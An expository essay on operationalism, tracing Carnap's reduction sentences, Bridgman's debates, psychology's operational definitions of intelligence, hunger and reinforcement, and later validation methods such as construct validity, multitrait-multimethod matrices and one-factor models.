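For instance, scientists might add the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so the burnt match counts as insoluble. If no sample of a substance has ever been in water, its solubility remains undetermined, though a further law may cover it later. Carnap described such laws as partly empirical and partly conventional, because scientists discover them in the cases they can test and then decide to use the word so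 that the laws hold in other cases too. Wedgwood made a similar decision when he applied his conversion rate from the oven to the furnace, and his case shows that such a decision can be wrong.

The problem of untested objects affects only the strict reading. On the provisional reading, the match is soluble or insoluble whether or not anyone wets it, and dipping it in water is one way to find out. Reduction sentences are a compromise, because they let a test fix part of a term's meaning and leave the rest to be settled later.

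### Two tests for one term

A single bilateral reduction sentence makes no claim about the world. If "soluble" has no earlier meaning, the sentence only lays down how to use the word, and no experiment could refute it. Carnap showed that this changes when scientists introduce one term by two tests. Suppose they adopt both

T₁(x) ⊃ (P(x) ≡ R₁(x)) and T₂(x) ⊃ (P(x) ≡ R₂(x)).

If x undergoes both tests, the first sentence makes P(x) equivalent to R₁(x) and the second makes it equivalent to R₂(x). The two results must therefore be equivalent to each other:

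(T₁(x) and T₂(x)) ⊃ (R₁(x) ≡ R₂(x)).

The new term P no longer appears. The remaining statement is an ordinary prediction that the two tests will agree on any object that undergoes both, and it may be false.

Carnap's example was the strength of an electric current. Physicists can measure it by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it turns a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it deposits from a solution. If each method has its own reduction sentence for the same term, the sentences together imply that a given movement of the needle goes with a given amount of silver. One ampere, for example, deposits about 67 milligrams of silver a minute. If the needle regularly indicated one ampere when the current deposited only 50 milligrams a minute, the sentences together would contradict the facts, and physicists would have to give up at least one of them, though logic alone would not determine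 which.

No experiment can refute a definition that rests on a single test, but a definition that uses several tests can fail if they disagree. Bridgman's rule avoids this risk by making each test define a separate concept. A disagreement between needle and silver then refutes at most a law connecting the two concepts, and both definitions stand. This protection requires the fragmentation of concepts to which Hempel objected. Physicists who speak of one current accept the risk, and they allow that any instrument may turn out to measure current badly.

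Carnap also hoped reduction sentences would help separate scientific terms from meaningless ones. Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, judges the resulting criterion almost trivial. Operationalism had a similar difficulty once its supporters relaxed it.

### What counts as an operation

Margenau's dilemma is between a narrow sense of "operation", which covers only laboratory procedures, and a broad one that includes pencil-and-paper reasoning. The narrow sense excludes too much because even simple measurements involve mental steps, such as counting when laying a rod along a field. *Operational Analysis and the Nature of Some Physical Concepts* (Whitrow, 1950) describes a meeting in London where C. C. L. Gregory asked Bridgman about the inside of stars, wondering whether the whole subject was a pencil-and-paper one because nobody can put a thermometer there. If only laboratory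 procedures give a concept meaning, then "the temperature at the centre of the Sun" has no meaning.

The broad sense admits such temperatures, because astronomers calculate them from observations. But it excludes very little, since almost any theory involves some calculation that eventually bears on an observation. Schlesinger reports the complaint that operationalism in this form is a platitude, because scientists would always have rejected a theory whose concepts had no bearing on anything observable. He replies that the attitude still affects what scientists expect. People who took mass times acceleration to be force itself, and not just a sign of it, assumed that electromagnetic forces would obey all of Newton's mechanics, although those forces arise from quite different sources. The example shows that the attitude makes a difference, but it is doubtful support for the attitude, since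 Newton's mechanics fails for fast charged particles.

Bridgman responded by accepting the broad sense, as he had in 1938. In 1953 he said that the operational view did not place "the slightest restriction" on theorists exploring their own mental constructions, provided that the theory connected to instruments somewhere. R. B. Lindsay replied that this made Bridgman's message the same as Einstein's. Bridgman still preferred instrumental operations where they were possible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that he never gave a convincing reason. He admitted that he had no analysis of what makes an operation suitable.

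He also came to doubt that anyone could draw the line. At the London meeting, the physicist Herbert Dingle offered the wavelength of light as a test case. A grating, a plate with fine parallel lines a distance d apart, sends light of one colour out at certain angles θ. The textbook equation is d sin θ = mλ, where m numbers the bright bands and λ is the wavelength. With lines 2,000 nanometres apart and a first band at 17.1°, λ is 588 nanometres. Dingle pointed out that nobody has measured the distance from one wave crest to the next. In his view, the equation's operational content is only that d sin θ/m stays the same for different gratings, bands and angles. He regarded the waves as a picture physicists may later replace.

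Bridgman replied that λ is more instrumental than that. The same lamp yields the same λ in other experiments, such as Newton's rings, the coloured circles that appear where a curved lens rests on flat glass. This answer is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his 1927 rule, because it treats two procedures as measurements of one quantity and relies on their agreement. Carnap's sentences for electric current acquire factual content in the same way.

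Chang answers Margenau by describing the variety of operations instead of using them to separate meaningful terms from meaningless ones, so he does not need to decide which kinds qualify. Measuring with a metre stick, for example, involves lining up the stick, seeing whether two marks coincide, and counting. This avoids the dilemma, but it also gives up the power to dismiss a question as a pseudo-problem, which had attracted many of Bridgman's readers. The dilemma has no force on the provisional reading either, because someone who treats a measurement as evidence does not care how much of it took place on paper. They must, however, show that the evidence bears on the quantity, a harder task that the strict reading avoids.

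Chang keeps operationalism as advice about testing. A theory has more empirical content when it specifies more relations that experiments could contradict, and the number of these depends on how many of its quantities scientists can measure independently. If λ is defined as whatever makes d sin θ = mλ true, a single reading from one grating cannot conflict with the equation, but a separate measurement of λ from Newton's rings could. Chang thinks this concern for testability explains much of Bridgman's suspicion of concepts extended without new measurements.

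## How psychology defined intelligence, hunger and reward by tests and behaviour

In the 1920s, many people doubted that intelligence could be measured, especially with a pencil-and-paper test, whereas nobody doubted that length exists when Bridgman asked what the word means. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* in 1923, four years before Bridgman's book, that "intelligence is what the tests test", and this became a standard defence of testing.

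Read strictly, the remark settles the dispute by definition. A child who scored badly because she couldn't hear the examiner would have low intelligence, and a parent who objected that the test misjudged her would have misunderstood the word. Green writes that if psychologists turned to operational definitions to answer doubts about their tests, they had "the wrong answer to the wrong problem". The sceptics were asking whether the tests measured anything real, and a definition cannot show that.

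### How Bridgman's ideas reached psychologists

Green credits the philosopher Herbert Feigl, who came to Harvard in 1930, with bringing Bridgman's approach to the attention of the university's psychologists. But others came across it independently. According to Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, B. F. Skinner, then a graduate student, heard about the book at around the same time from Cuthbert Daniel, who had come to Harvard to work with Bridgman. Also in 1930, the Pittsburgh psychologist H. M. Johnson applied Bridgman's method to Fechner's law, a formula from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli:

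γ = k log(β/b).

Here β is the size of a stimulus such as a sound, b is the threshold at which a person first notices it, and k is a constant. If k is 1 and the logarithm is to base 10, a sound at 100 times the threshold has a γ of 2, and one at 1,000 times the threshold has a γ of 3. Psychologists commonly took γ to be how intense the sound feels. Johnson objected that γ is only a number calculated from measurements of the other quantities. Anyone who claims that γ equals felt intensity needs a separate measure of felt intensity to compare it with. Johnson thought the question was hardly worth a busy person's time without one. A more cautious conclusion would be that nobody had yet tested the claim.

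In two articles in 1935, Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens argued that psychologists should define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations, and he promised "the revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". He later proposed that every operation depends on a more basic one, telling things apart. If two observers cannot agree whether a man is angry, they can ask whether he is violent, then whether his movements are sudden, and as a last resort whether he moved at all. The psychologist Sigmund Koch recalled that within a few years "virtually everyone in psychology" was some kind of operationist.

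Bridgman disliked the result. Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only the observable behaviour of animals and people, hoped operations would keep private experience out of science, but Bridgman thought science depended on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1936 he was saying privately of Stevens, "I have rather washed my hands of him."

### Two questions from 1945

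In 1945 the *Psychological Review* published a symposium in which its editor put eleven questions about operational definitions to six contributors. They were Boring, Bridgman, Feigl, Skinner, Carroll Pratt and Harold Israel, a strong critic of operationism. One question was whether two different operations always define two constructs. Another was how anyone can speak of improving a test when there is no criterion outside the test. The table gives Green's summary of the answers.

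| | Can two operations define one construct? | How can anyone improve a defining test? |
|---|---|---|
| Boring | Only when someone has established that they are equivalent | By establishing its equivalence to something else |
| Bridgman | It is never safe to assume so | The test only starts a process of "spiral approximation" |
| Feigl | Empirical laws supply the rules of equivalence | The test only starts a long process of adjustment and redefinition |
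| Israel | Never, so operationism multiplies concepts | No answer |
| Skinner | Only if both result in the same response | No answer |
| Pratt | No answer | No answer |

Israel, though a critic, answered the first question with Bridgman's 1927 rule, which he now stated more firmly than Bridgman did. Boring and Feigl treated whether two operations belong to the same concept as an empirical question, as physicists do when they compare measurements made with a rod and a theodolite.

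The second question is harder for someone who thinks that intelligence is what the tests test. Suppose psychologists replace a third of the items in an intelligence test, and many children change places in the ranking. Under Boring's answer, the psychologists can compare both versions with something else, such as school marks, and call the new version an improvement if it predicts marks better. But they are then judging the test by an outside standard, and intelligence is no longer just what the tests test. They could define intelligence by school marks instead, but the same question would then arise about how to improve the marking.

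Bridgman and Feigl avoided this regress by treating the first test as a provisional starting point, which fits what test designers do.

The contributors disagreed about other basic matters. Boring wrote that "science does not consider private data", while Bridgman argued that the most important part of science is private. Boring found an "essential agreement" among the papers. Green's table suggests that they agreed less than Boring claimed, and Green warns that even the table may exaggerate the agreement, because the contributors often seemed to be writing about different subjects.

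### Hunger on an electrified grid

Intelligence tests at least came with scores. Psychologists who studied motivation first had to find something to count. Edward Tolman, who worked with rats at the University of California, Berkeley, read Bridgman's book after a visit to Vienna in the early 1930s. He wanted to keep terms such as "purpose" and "demand", which stricter behaviourists distrusted, by attaching them to experiments. He called such states *intervening variables*, since they come between what an experimenter does to an animal and what the animal then does. He defined a rat's demand for food by this procedure:

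1. Withhold food from the rat for a set number of hours.
2. Place food on the far side of an electrified grid, and count how many times the rat crosses the grid in a fixed period.
3. Repeat this with different periods without food, and plot the crossings against the hours.
4. In later experiments, look up the rat's hours without food on the curve and read off its demand for food.

In the fourth step, the experimenter uses the curve to measure hunger. A rat exploring a maze may show no obvious sign of hunger, but an experimenter who knows when it last ate can read a figure for its hunger off the curve. Green doubts that this figure would be much use, because a rat's willingness to cross a painful grid may reveal little about how it will act elsewhere.

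Tolman reported that crossings increased with time since feeding up to 48 hours, stayed near that maximum up to 96 hours, and then dropped. If crossings define hunger, a rat gets no hungrier between 48 and 96 hours without food, and then becomes less hungry without eating.

Green's explanation is that after 48 hours the rats were running as much as they could, and that by 96 hours starvation was starting to weaken them. Let d(h) be the number of crossings that hunger would produce after h hours if the rat never tired, and c(h) the largest number its strength allows. The experimenter counts the smaller of the two:

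B(h) = min(d(h), c(h)).

Suppose a rat is strong enough to make at most 18 crossings. As it gets hungrier, the count rises with its hunger, from 10 to 15. When it is hungry enough for 25 or even 40 crossings, the count stays at 18. When starvation has weakened the rat so that it can make only 12, the count falls to 12, the same as for a strong rat with a mild appetite. The procedure is the same throughout, but the count depends first on the rat's hunger and later on its strength.

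Green points out that Tolman's score measured tolerance of electric shock as well as bodily need, so a starving but timid rat might cross less often than a bold one that had missed a single meal.

The grid results alone do not establish that exhaustion explains the curve. Green calls the idea that hunger subsides by itself "nonsense", but people who fast for several days sometimes report that their hunger fades. An experimenter could test the exhaustion explanation by making the rats run for another reason, such as to escape from cold water. If they ran just as hard after 100 hours without food as after 48, weakness would not explain the drop in crossings. This test is worth running only if hunger is something other than the number of crossings. On the strict reading, hunger is the number of crossings, so Tolman's curve already shows how hunger changes.

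Tolman also used a simpler measure, the number of hours since the last feeding, which can only rise. Green thinks this is probably a fairly good definition for anyone who wants a purely empirical one. But it describes only what the experimenter did, not the rat's condition, so all rats that last ate at noon are equally hungry by definition. A brain operation made it much harder to accept that they are.

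### Rats that ate more and worked less

Eating is the most obvious sign of hunger, and it can be very regular. Verhaegh reports that in 1930 Skinner measured how much food rats had eaten at each moment of a two-hour meal. The amount N after time t followed the formula N = Ktⁿ, where K is a constant and n was always between 0.67 and 0.71, even when he changed the rat or the size of the food. If n is 0.7, a rat eats about 62 per cent of its meal in the first hour. This regularity makes the amount eaten look like a good measure of hunger.

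In 1950 Neal Miller, C. J. Bailey and J. A. Stevenson compared this measure with others. *Effects of Tegmental Lesions on Motivated Behavior in Rats* (Ehrlich, 1960) describes their experiment on rats with damage to the ventromedial nuclei, two small clusters of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Researchers already knew that this damage makes rats overeat for months, sometimes until they have doubled their weight. Miller and his colleagues predicted that the operated rats would also do better than normal rats at tasks for food, but the operated rats did worse.

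| Test | Operated rats compared with normal rats |
|---|---|
| Food freely available | Ate more |
| Food in a box with a lid to push off | Ate more |
| The same box with a weight on the lid | Ate less |
| Food containing a little quinine, which is bitter | Ate much less than before, though the same amount did not disturb normal rats |

Philip Teitelbaum found a similar pattern in 1957 with rats that had to earn all their food by pressing a bar during a 12-hour period. The operated rats pressed more than normal rats and got more food when each piece required only a few presses, but they pressed less and got less when each piece required many.

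Miller and his colleagues put "hunger" in quotation marks in their title, which said that the operation had decreased it while increasing food intake. A popular explanation was that the damage had removed whatever normally stops a meal. On this account, the operated rats were no hungrier than others, and perhaps less hungry, but could not stop eating once they started. Teitelbaum proposed that the rats overreacted to both good and bad tastes and textures in food, which would explain the quinine result.

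These other measures had their own problems. Obese rats might have left the weighted lid alone because their weight made the work harder, or because exertion overheated them. The quinine test also seems to have depended on obesity. Teitelbaum found that an amount of quinine that severely reduced eating in obese operated rats had equally little effect on normal rats and on operated rats that had not yet become fat. Even the amount rats ate freely depended on the food. Some of the operated rats that Miller's group tested did not overeat on dry chow, but ate significantly more when given a fatty synthetic diet.

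More than twenty years later, Porter and Allen, in *Food-motivated performance as a function of weight loss in hypothalamic hyperphagic rats*, tried to separate hunger from body weight. They trained 11 female rats to press a bar for pellets and then damaged the ventromedial nuclei of six of them. Starting two days after surgery, before any had become fat, they reduced every rat's weight by 5, 10, 15 and then 20 per cent, and tested the rats for four days at each level. They then let the rats eat freely for 51 days. The operated rats, which had averaged 277 grams before surgery, gained an average of 139.5 grams over that weight, while the others gained 34.8 grams. Porter and Allen then repeated the tests, calculating the percentages from the new weights.

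Both groups pressed faster as they lost more weight, and their rates never differed significantly. Porter and Allen noted that this contradicted Miller's and Teitelbaum's results. But with six rats in one group and five in the other, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The operated rats did press more slowly when obese than they had before, although the result (t = 2.03 for six animals) barely passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, and only on a one-sided test. The task was also less demanding than Teitelbaum's. A press produced a pellet only after an unpredictable interval that averaged one minute, so a rat that pressed twice as fast earned hardly any more food.

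Porter and Allen also had to decide when two rats count as equally deprived, and they chose equal percentage weight loss. An obese rat of about 416 grams that loses 20 per cent of its weight still weighs about 333 grams, which is 56 grams more than the operated rats' average before surgery. Porter and Allen's standard treats it as being as deprived as a normal rat that has lost 20 per cent, although it would not count as deprived at all if judged by its weight before surgery. The choice of standard can affect the result. In an experiment Porter and Allen cite, by Marks and Remley (1972), operated rats pressed as much as normal rats when reduced to 90 per cent of normal rats' weight, but less when reduced to 90 per cent of their own obese weight. In a 1961 experiment by Falk, operated rats that were still in the phase of rapid weight gain, but were kept at 75 to 80 per cent of normal weight,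 pressed more than usual.

On the strict reading, free-eating hunger, weighted-lid hunger and quinine hunger are different concepts, so the results do not conflict, even though the surgery increased the first and decreased the other two. The researchers treated the results as conflicting, which led them to ask whether starting a meal and stopping one depend on different mechanisms. Psychologists later found that people's preferences can similarly reverse depending on how an experimenter asks about them.

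### What makes something a reinforcer

Psychologists who study learning call an event a *reinforcer* if it strengthens the behaviour that comes before it, as a food pellet strengthens bar pressing. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which held that animals repeat actions that lead to a satisfying state of affairs. He defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep.

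Critics thought this was circular. If psychologists can identify a satisfying result only by seeing that the animal learned, they cannot use the satisfaction to explain the learning. In a review of the law's history, Postman noted that a critic could reduce the definition to "the animal does what it does because it does it", though he thought this was probably not entirely fair.

In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), Meehl agreed that there was something uncomfortable about the definition of "reinforcer", but argued that the law was not circular in either of the usual senses. The definition does not depend on the word it defines, because an observer can tell that a rat is turning right more often without knowing what reinforcement is. And no one had tried to prove the law by assuming it. The real worry was that the law might be true by definition, and therefore not a finding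 about animals.

Defining reinforcers by something other than learning would avoid this problem, and Meehl considered three options. A definition based on pleasure would exclude unconscious motives and animals that cannot report what they feel. Nobody knew of a physical property that all rewards share, and nobody could yet specify which events in the nervous system make something reinforcing. He therefore returned to behaviour and imagined a Martian scientist, who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze.

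1. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often. After many runs it almost always turns right.
2. The Martian lists what happens when the rat turns right. It gets closer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, enters a box with knots in the wood, moves closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds sunflower seeds.
3. The Martian changes these things one at a time. Only the seeds make much difference, and their effect depends on how long ago the rat was fed.
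4. The Martian then uses the seeds to reward other actions, such as pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles, and finds that the rat learns these too.

By the third step the seeds meet Meehl's definition of a reinforcer, a stimulus that strengthens at least one response the animal can learn. The definition does not guarantee the result of the fourth step, because seeds might have strengthened only right turns. Meehl called a reinforcer *trans-situational* if it strengthens every response the animal can learn. His Weak Law of Effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His Strong Law is that animals learn only when a trans-situational reinforcer is present. Experiments could disprove either law.

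Meehl's approach follows the same logic as Carnap's two tests for electric current. Meehl identifies a reinforcer by its success in one situation, and the Weak Law predicts that it will succeed in the others.

The solution depends on the word "learnable". Meehl excluded responses that require an animal to notice differences it cannot perceive, that are too complex for its species, or that compete with a much stronger response. A very hungry cat, for example, will probably never learn to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box to earn food. If an experimenter excused every failure in this way, nothing could refute the law. Meehl answered that a failure counts against the law when earlier work has shown that the animal can learn the response, for instance by training the same response with a different reinforcer. But he also observed that when food fails to train an animal, psychologists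 almost always look for a fault in the task rather than the food. This is sensible with a reinforcer that has worked hundreds of times, though it could delay the discovery of a real exception.

Meehl also considered the practical objection that the label "reinforcer" may seem useless if people can only identify a reinforcer by seeing whether it strengthens behaviour. He replied that they do not have to test it again with each animal and each task. After enough experience with a species, psychologists can recognize reinforcers by their physical properties, and they can expect any non-toxic food that contains sugar to work on animals from rats to humans.

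This removes the circularity, but it does not measure how much an animal wants something. The Weak Law requires only that a reinforcer strengthen each response to some extent. Meehl thought that very few reinforcers would qualify if they had to strengthen all responses equally. Food could therefore be a trans-situational reinforcer for both Miller's operated rats and his normal ones, even though the two groups differed greatly in how hard they would work for it. Meehl's definition also does not show that a reinforcer is good for the animal or that the animal enjoys it. Reward in machine learning differs from both wanting and reinforcement because it is a number that the designers specify.

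### Green and Feest on the same history

Green thinks that psychologists misunderstood Bridgman from the start. Bridgman wanted to replace unobservable concepts with operations, but Tolman kept those concepts and used operations to make them respectable, which Green calls turning operationism "inside-out". Late in life, Tolman admitted that his intervening variables had come mainly from his own inner experience. In Green's view, Clark Hull, who built an influential theory of learning around drive, misunderstood Bridgman even more. Hull wrote that the moral of Bridgman's book was that an intervening variable is always an inference from something else. Green replies that the book does not contain the term "intervening variable", and that Bridgman equated a concept with its operations instead of inferring one from the other. Hull also misdated the book by 11 years.

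Green argues that psychologists went on using operational definitions after philosophers, and Bridgman himself, had rejected operationalism. He took 20 textbooks on research design more or less at random from the shelves of two university libraries. Nineteen presented operational definitions as central to good science, and 17 of those gave little or no attention to their problems. The sample is small and informal, but the result is lopsided enough to support his point about teaching.

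*Operationism in psychology* (Feest, 2025) gives a more charitable account of Stevens, Tolman and Hull. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, Feest says that most psychologists, even in the early days, did not believe that a concept was "nothing but" what a test measured. They used operational definitions as tools for studying things they did not yet understand. Feest's main example is implicit memory, which affects what people do without their knowing that they are remembering. Researchers first identified it through priming tests, which detect the influence of earlier experience without asking people to recall it. Under some conditions people did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, so researchers had reason to suspect a separate kind of memory before they could say much about it. Defining it by the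 priming test let them start studying it, and could later lead them to other tests.

Green's and Feest's accounts of practice are largely compatible. Both think that Tolman's operations pointed to something beyond themselves. Green calls this a misreading of Bridgman, Feest calls it a reasonable way to do research, and it could easily be both. Feest's account fits Tolman better than Stevens, whom Verhaegh quotes as writing in 1946 that a psychological concept means "nothing more" than the operations used to observe it, which is hard to read as a provisional statement. Verhaegh concludes from archives that Stevens's Harvard colleagues mostly used operationism to justify views they already held and to attack rival schools. In 1932, for instance, Skinner listed operational definitions of all psychological concepts among his career goals, under the heading "Behaviorism vs. Psychology".

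The practical results were mixed. Koch, who had welcomed operationism in 1941 as a renaissance, concluded in 1954 that Hull had never securely tied his variables to measurements, so the theory failed even by Hull's own looser standard. The hunger experiments support Feest's view better. Researchers first measured hunger by the amount eaten, found that this disagreed with other measures, and revised their ideas about what the brain damage had done. They could do this because they did not define hunger by any one measure.

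Green's more serious objection is that the provisional reading brings back the problem Bridgman was trying to solve. If high blood pressure is only a symptom of anger, psychologists have to explain what anger is and how they know it is there. Using several measures does not make the strict reading work either. In *Operationism again*, Green repeats L. J. Russell's 1928 objection that the strict reading leaves "nothing for the operations to converge upon". Green fully agrees that experimenters should use several measures, but thinks that doing so already assumes the measures are all of a single thing.

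This objection probably should not stop anyone from using the provisional reading. Astronomers infer the temperature at the centre of the Sun in much the same way, and they can be wrong about it. Green points out that, on the provisional reading, the best measure of anger is the one that correlates most highly with anger itself. The practical difficulty is that psychologists cannot calculate this correlation, because they have no record of people's true levels of anger to compare with their blood pressure. They can only calculate how well one fallible measure agrees with another.

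## Using several measurements to identify one quantity

In the 1950s psychologists developed several ways of checking a measure without knowing people's true scores, all relying on agreement between fallible measures. Surveyors also check one instrument against another, such as a rod against a theodolite, but psychological measures agree much more loosely, and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the traits they are meant to measure. For example, scores on two questionnaires about different traits may agree because some people say yes to every question. Psychologists therefore had to find out why measures agreed.

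### Ruling out rival explanations

In 1956 W. R. Garner, H. W. Hake and C. W. Eriksen recommended what they called *converging operations*, two or more procedures that together rule out explanations each would leave open by itself.

Suppose people need a longer flash to report an obscene word than a neutral one. They may be slower to see the obscene word, or they may see it just as quickly but hesitate to say it. Repeating the same experiment would not show which. But the experimenter can ask people to say a neutral word whenever they see an obscene one, and an obscene word whenever they see a neutral one. If people need the longer flash when the obscene word is on the screen, they are slower to see it, and if they need it when they have to say the obscene word, they are reluctant to say it.

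Garner had already used this approach to study loudness. When listeners pick a tone that sounds half as loud as another, their choice may depend on how loud the tones seem or on which comparison tones the experimenter offers. Campbell and Fiske (1959) report in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that Garner could not distinguish these explanations with a single method, but that several methods together suggested the choice depended on the comparison tones.

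In 2001 R. C. Grace argued that converging operations had solved the main problems of operationism. Green objected that, if operationism is read strictly, the operations have nothing to converge on. Campbell and Fiske quoted Bridgman's rule of one concept per operation and said they were departing from it.

### A network of expected relations

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" while deciding what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, set out the reasoning behind the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They were concerned with cases in which no single outcome is an adequate standard for the test. For example, hours since feeding is not an adequate standard for hunger as a bodily need, because an active animal uses up its food faster.

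Their alternative was a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve observations. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists can therefore speak of the temperature of the Sun and of the air in a room, although no procedure works on both.

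Cronbach and Meehl gave an invented example of a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no such relation.) The test could instead measure academic ambition. But its scores also correlate .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

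A network can also lead scientists to reject the standard they started with. People first judged temperature by touch, and mercury thermometers roughly matched what they felt. Observers then found that they agreed with one another more when they used mercury, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer over their sense of touch when the two differed. Cronbach and Meehl thought the same had happened with Alfred Binet's intelligence test. Psychologists first valued it because its scores tended to match teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for an explanation in the child's personality or study habits, or in the teachers.

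This is a better answer to the 1945 question about improving a defining test than most of the symposium's contributors gave. But the case is weaker for intelligence than for temperature, because no theory explained intelligence scores as well as kinetic theory explained thermometers.

Cronbach and Meehl also wanted psychologists to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least .40² = 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, at least .60² = 36 per cent may be relevant. The share that comes from creativity would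 then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. The lower figure is tentative, because the test and the puzzle may share something other than creativity.

A sparse network typically gives a wide range like this one. When two tests of one construct fail to correlate, researchers cannot tell from the result whether the fault is in one of the tests or in the construct. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychology's laws were vague, and that psychologists would therefore not know precisely what anxiety is until they knew more of the laws involving it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

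### Hunger and thirst in a matrix

Campbell and Fiske wanted to check the measures of a trait before anyone tested theories about it. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because scores depend on both. To separate the effects of the two, a psychologist has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the results in a table, which they called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

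One of their examples came from a 1937 study of rats by E. E. Anderson. He measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box, in which a rat must cross a barrier to reach what it wants, and with an activity wheel, which records how much the rat runs. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent a measure is when repeated. Anderson gave no reliability for thirst in the obstruction box.

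| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | .54 | – | | |
| Hunger, wheel | .48 | .31 | (.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | .35 | .33 | .87 | (.92) |

Campbell and Fiske's four requirements apply as follows:

1. *Two methods of measuring one trait should agree.* The box and the wheel correlate .48 for hunger and .33 for thirst, so there is some agreement.
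2. *They should agree better than measures that share neither trait nor method.* Those correlations are .31 and .35. Hunger passes, with .48, but thirst narrowly fails, with .33.
3. *They should also agree better than measures of different traits by one method.* Hunger and thirst correlate .54 in the box and .87 on the wheel. Both traits fail.
4. *The traits should be related in the same way whichever method is used.* This needs at least three traits. Anderson also measured sex drive, and in the box the closest pair was thirst and sex (.70), while on the wheel it was hunger and thirst (.87). The sex measures were not fully comparable, however, because Anderson took one before the rats had a chance to mate and the other afterwards.

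The wheel hardly distinguished hunger from thirst. The correlation between its hunger and thirst scores was about as high as the reliability of each score. Unreliable measures lower a correlation, and a standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For hunger and thirst on the wheel, this gives .87/√(.83 × .92), or almost exactly 1. For hunger in the box and on the wheel, it raises .48 to about .69. The two hunger scores therefore had something in common, but the wheel probably recorded mostly how much each rat liked to run.

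Someone who saw only the correlation of .48 might have reported it as good evidence for a hunger drive. Campbell and Fiske thought isolated figures like this had made psychological tests look better than they were. In the studies they collected, method usually contributed more to the scores than trait did. In a 1934 study, for example, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

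The best results they found came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings of assertiveness correlated .46 with teammates' ratings of the same trait. Even in this study, they correlated slightly better, at .48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

A matrix can show only how much a measure overlaps with the other measures in it, so it cannot prove that a trait differs from every other trait. A measure of social poise might overlap little with a measure of artistic interests, for example, but still be indistinguishable from a measure of leadership.

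### One factor behind several measures

Psychologists often go further and estimate an unobserved quantity that would account for the correlations. This is a *latent variable*, and in the method known as factor analysis it is called a factor. The simplest model has one factor, F, and describes each measure X_i as

X_i = λ_i F + e_i.

The loading λ_i is the strength of the measure's relation to the factor, and e_i is everything else that affects the score. The model assumes that the errors e_i are uncorrelated with F and with one another. If every X_i and F are standardized, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation between two measures is

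r_ij = λ_i λ_j.

Suppose three measures of anger have the correlations r₁₂ = .42, r₁₃ = .48 and r₂₃ = .56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only λ₁²:

λ₁² = (.42 × .48)/.56 = .36.

The first loading is therefore .6. Dividing .42 and .48 by .6 gives loadings of .7 and .8 for the other two measures, and .7 × .8 equals .56, the correlation between them. The model thus estimates how closely each measure follows the factor, although nobody has observed the factor.

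The good fit is not evidence for the model, however, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The exceptions are sets that would require a squared loading above 1, which is impossible. For instance, correlations of .8, .8 and .3 would make λ₁² about 2.1.

With a fourth measure, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail. If the fourth loading is .5, the new correlations should be .30, .35 and .40. Any one-factor model also requires three products, called tetrads, to be equal:

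r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃.

Here the three products are .42 × .40, .48 × .35 and .30 × .56, and all equal .168. If the third and fourth measures had correlated .60 instead of .40, the first product would have been .252, and one factor could not have explained the correlations.

Psychologists disagree about what a factor is. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who criticized researchers for naming factors and then treating them as real. If verbal ability is whatever certain tests have in common, he wrote, the term is "nothing more than a shorthand for the observations of the correlations". This amounts to the strict reading applied to a whole set of tests. Cronbach and Meehl allowed psychologists to treat factors either as real dimensions of people or as a convenient frame of reference, but warned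 that treating them as real carried a substantial burden of proof.

### When the measures share a bias

The model assumes that the measures have nothing in common except the factor, and it cannot detect every violation of this assumption. Suppose four questionnaires about honesty also reflect people's wish to look good. Each score has a loading of .3 on honesty and .6 on this wish, and the two are unrelated. Every pair of questionnaires then correlates

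.3 × .3 + .6 × .6 = .45.

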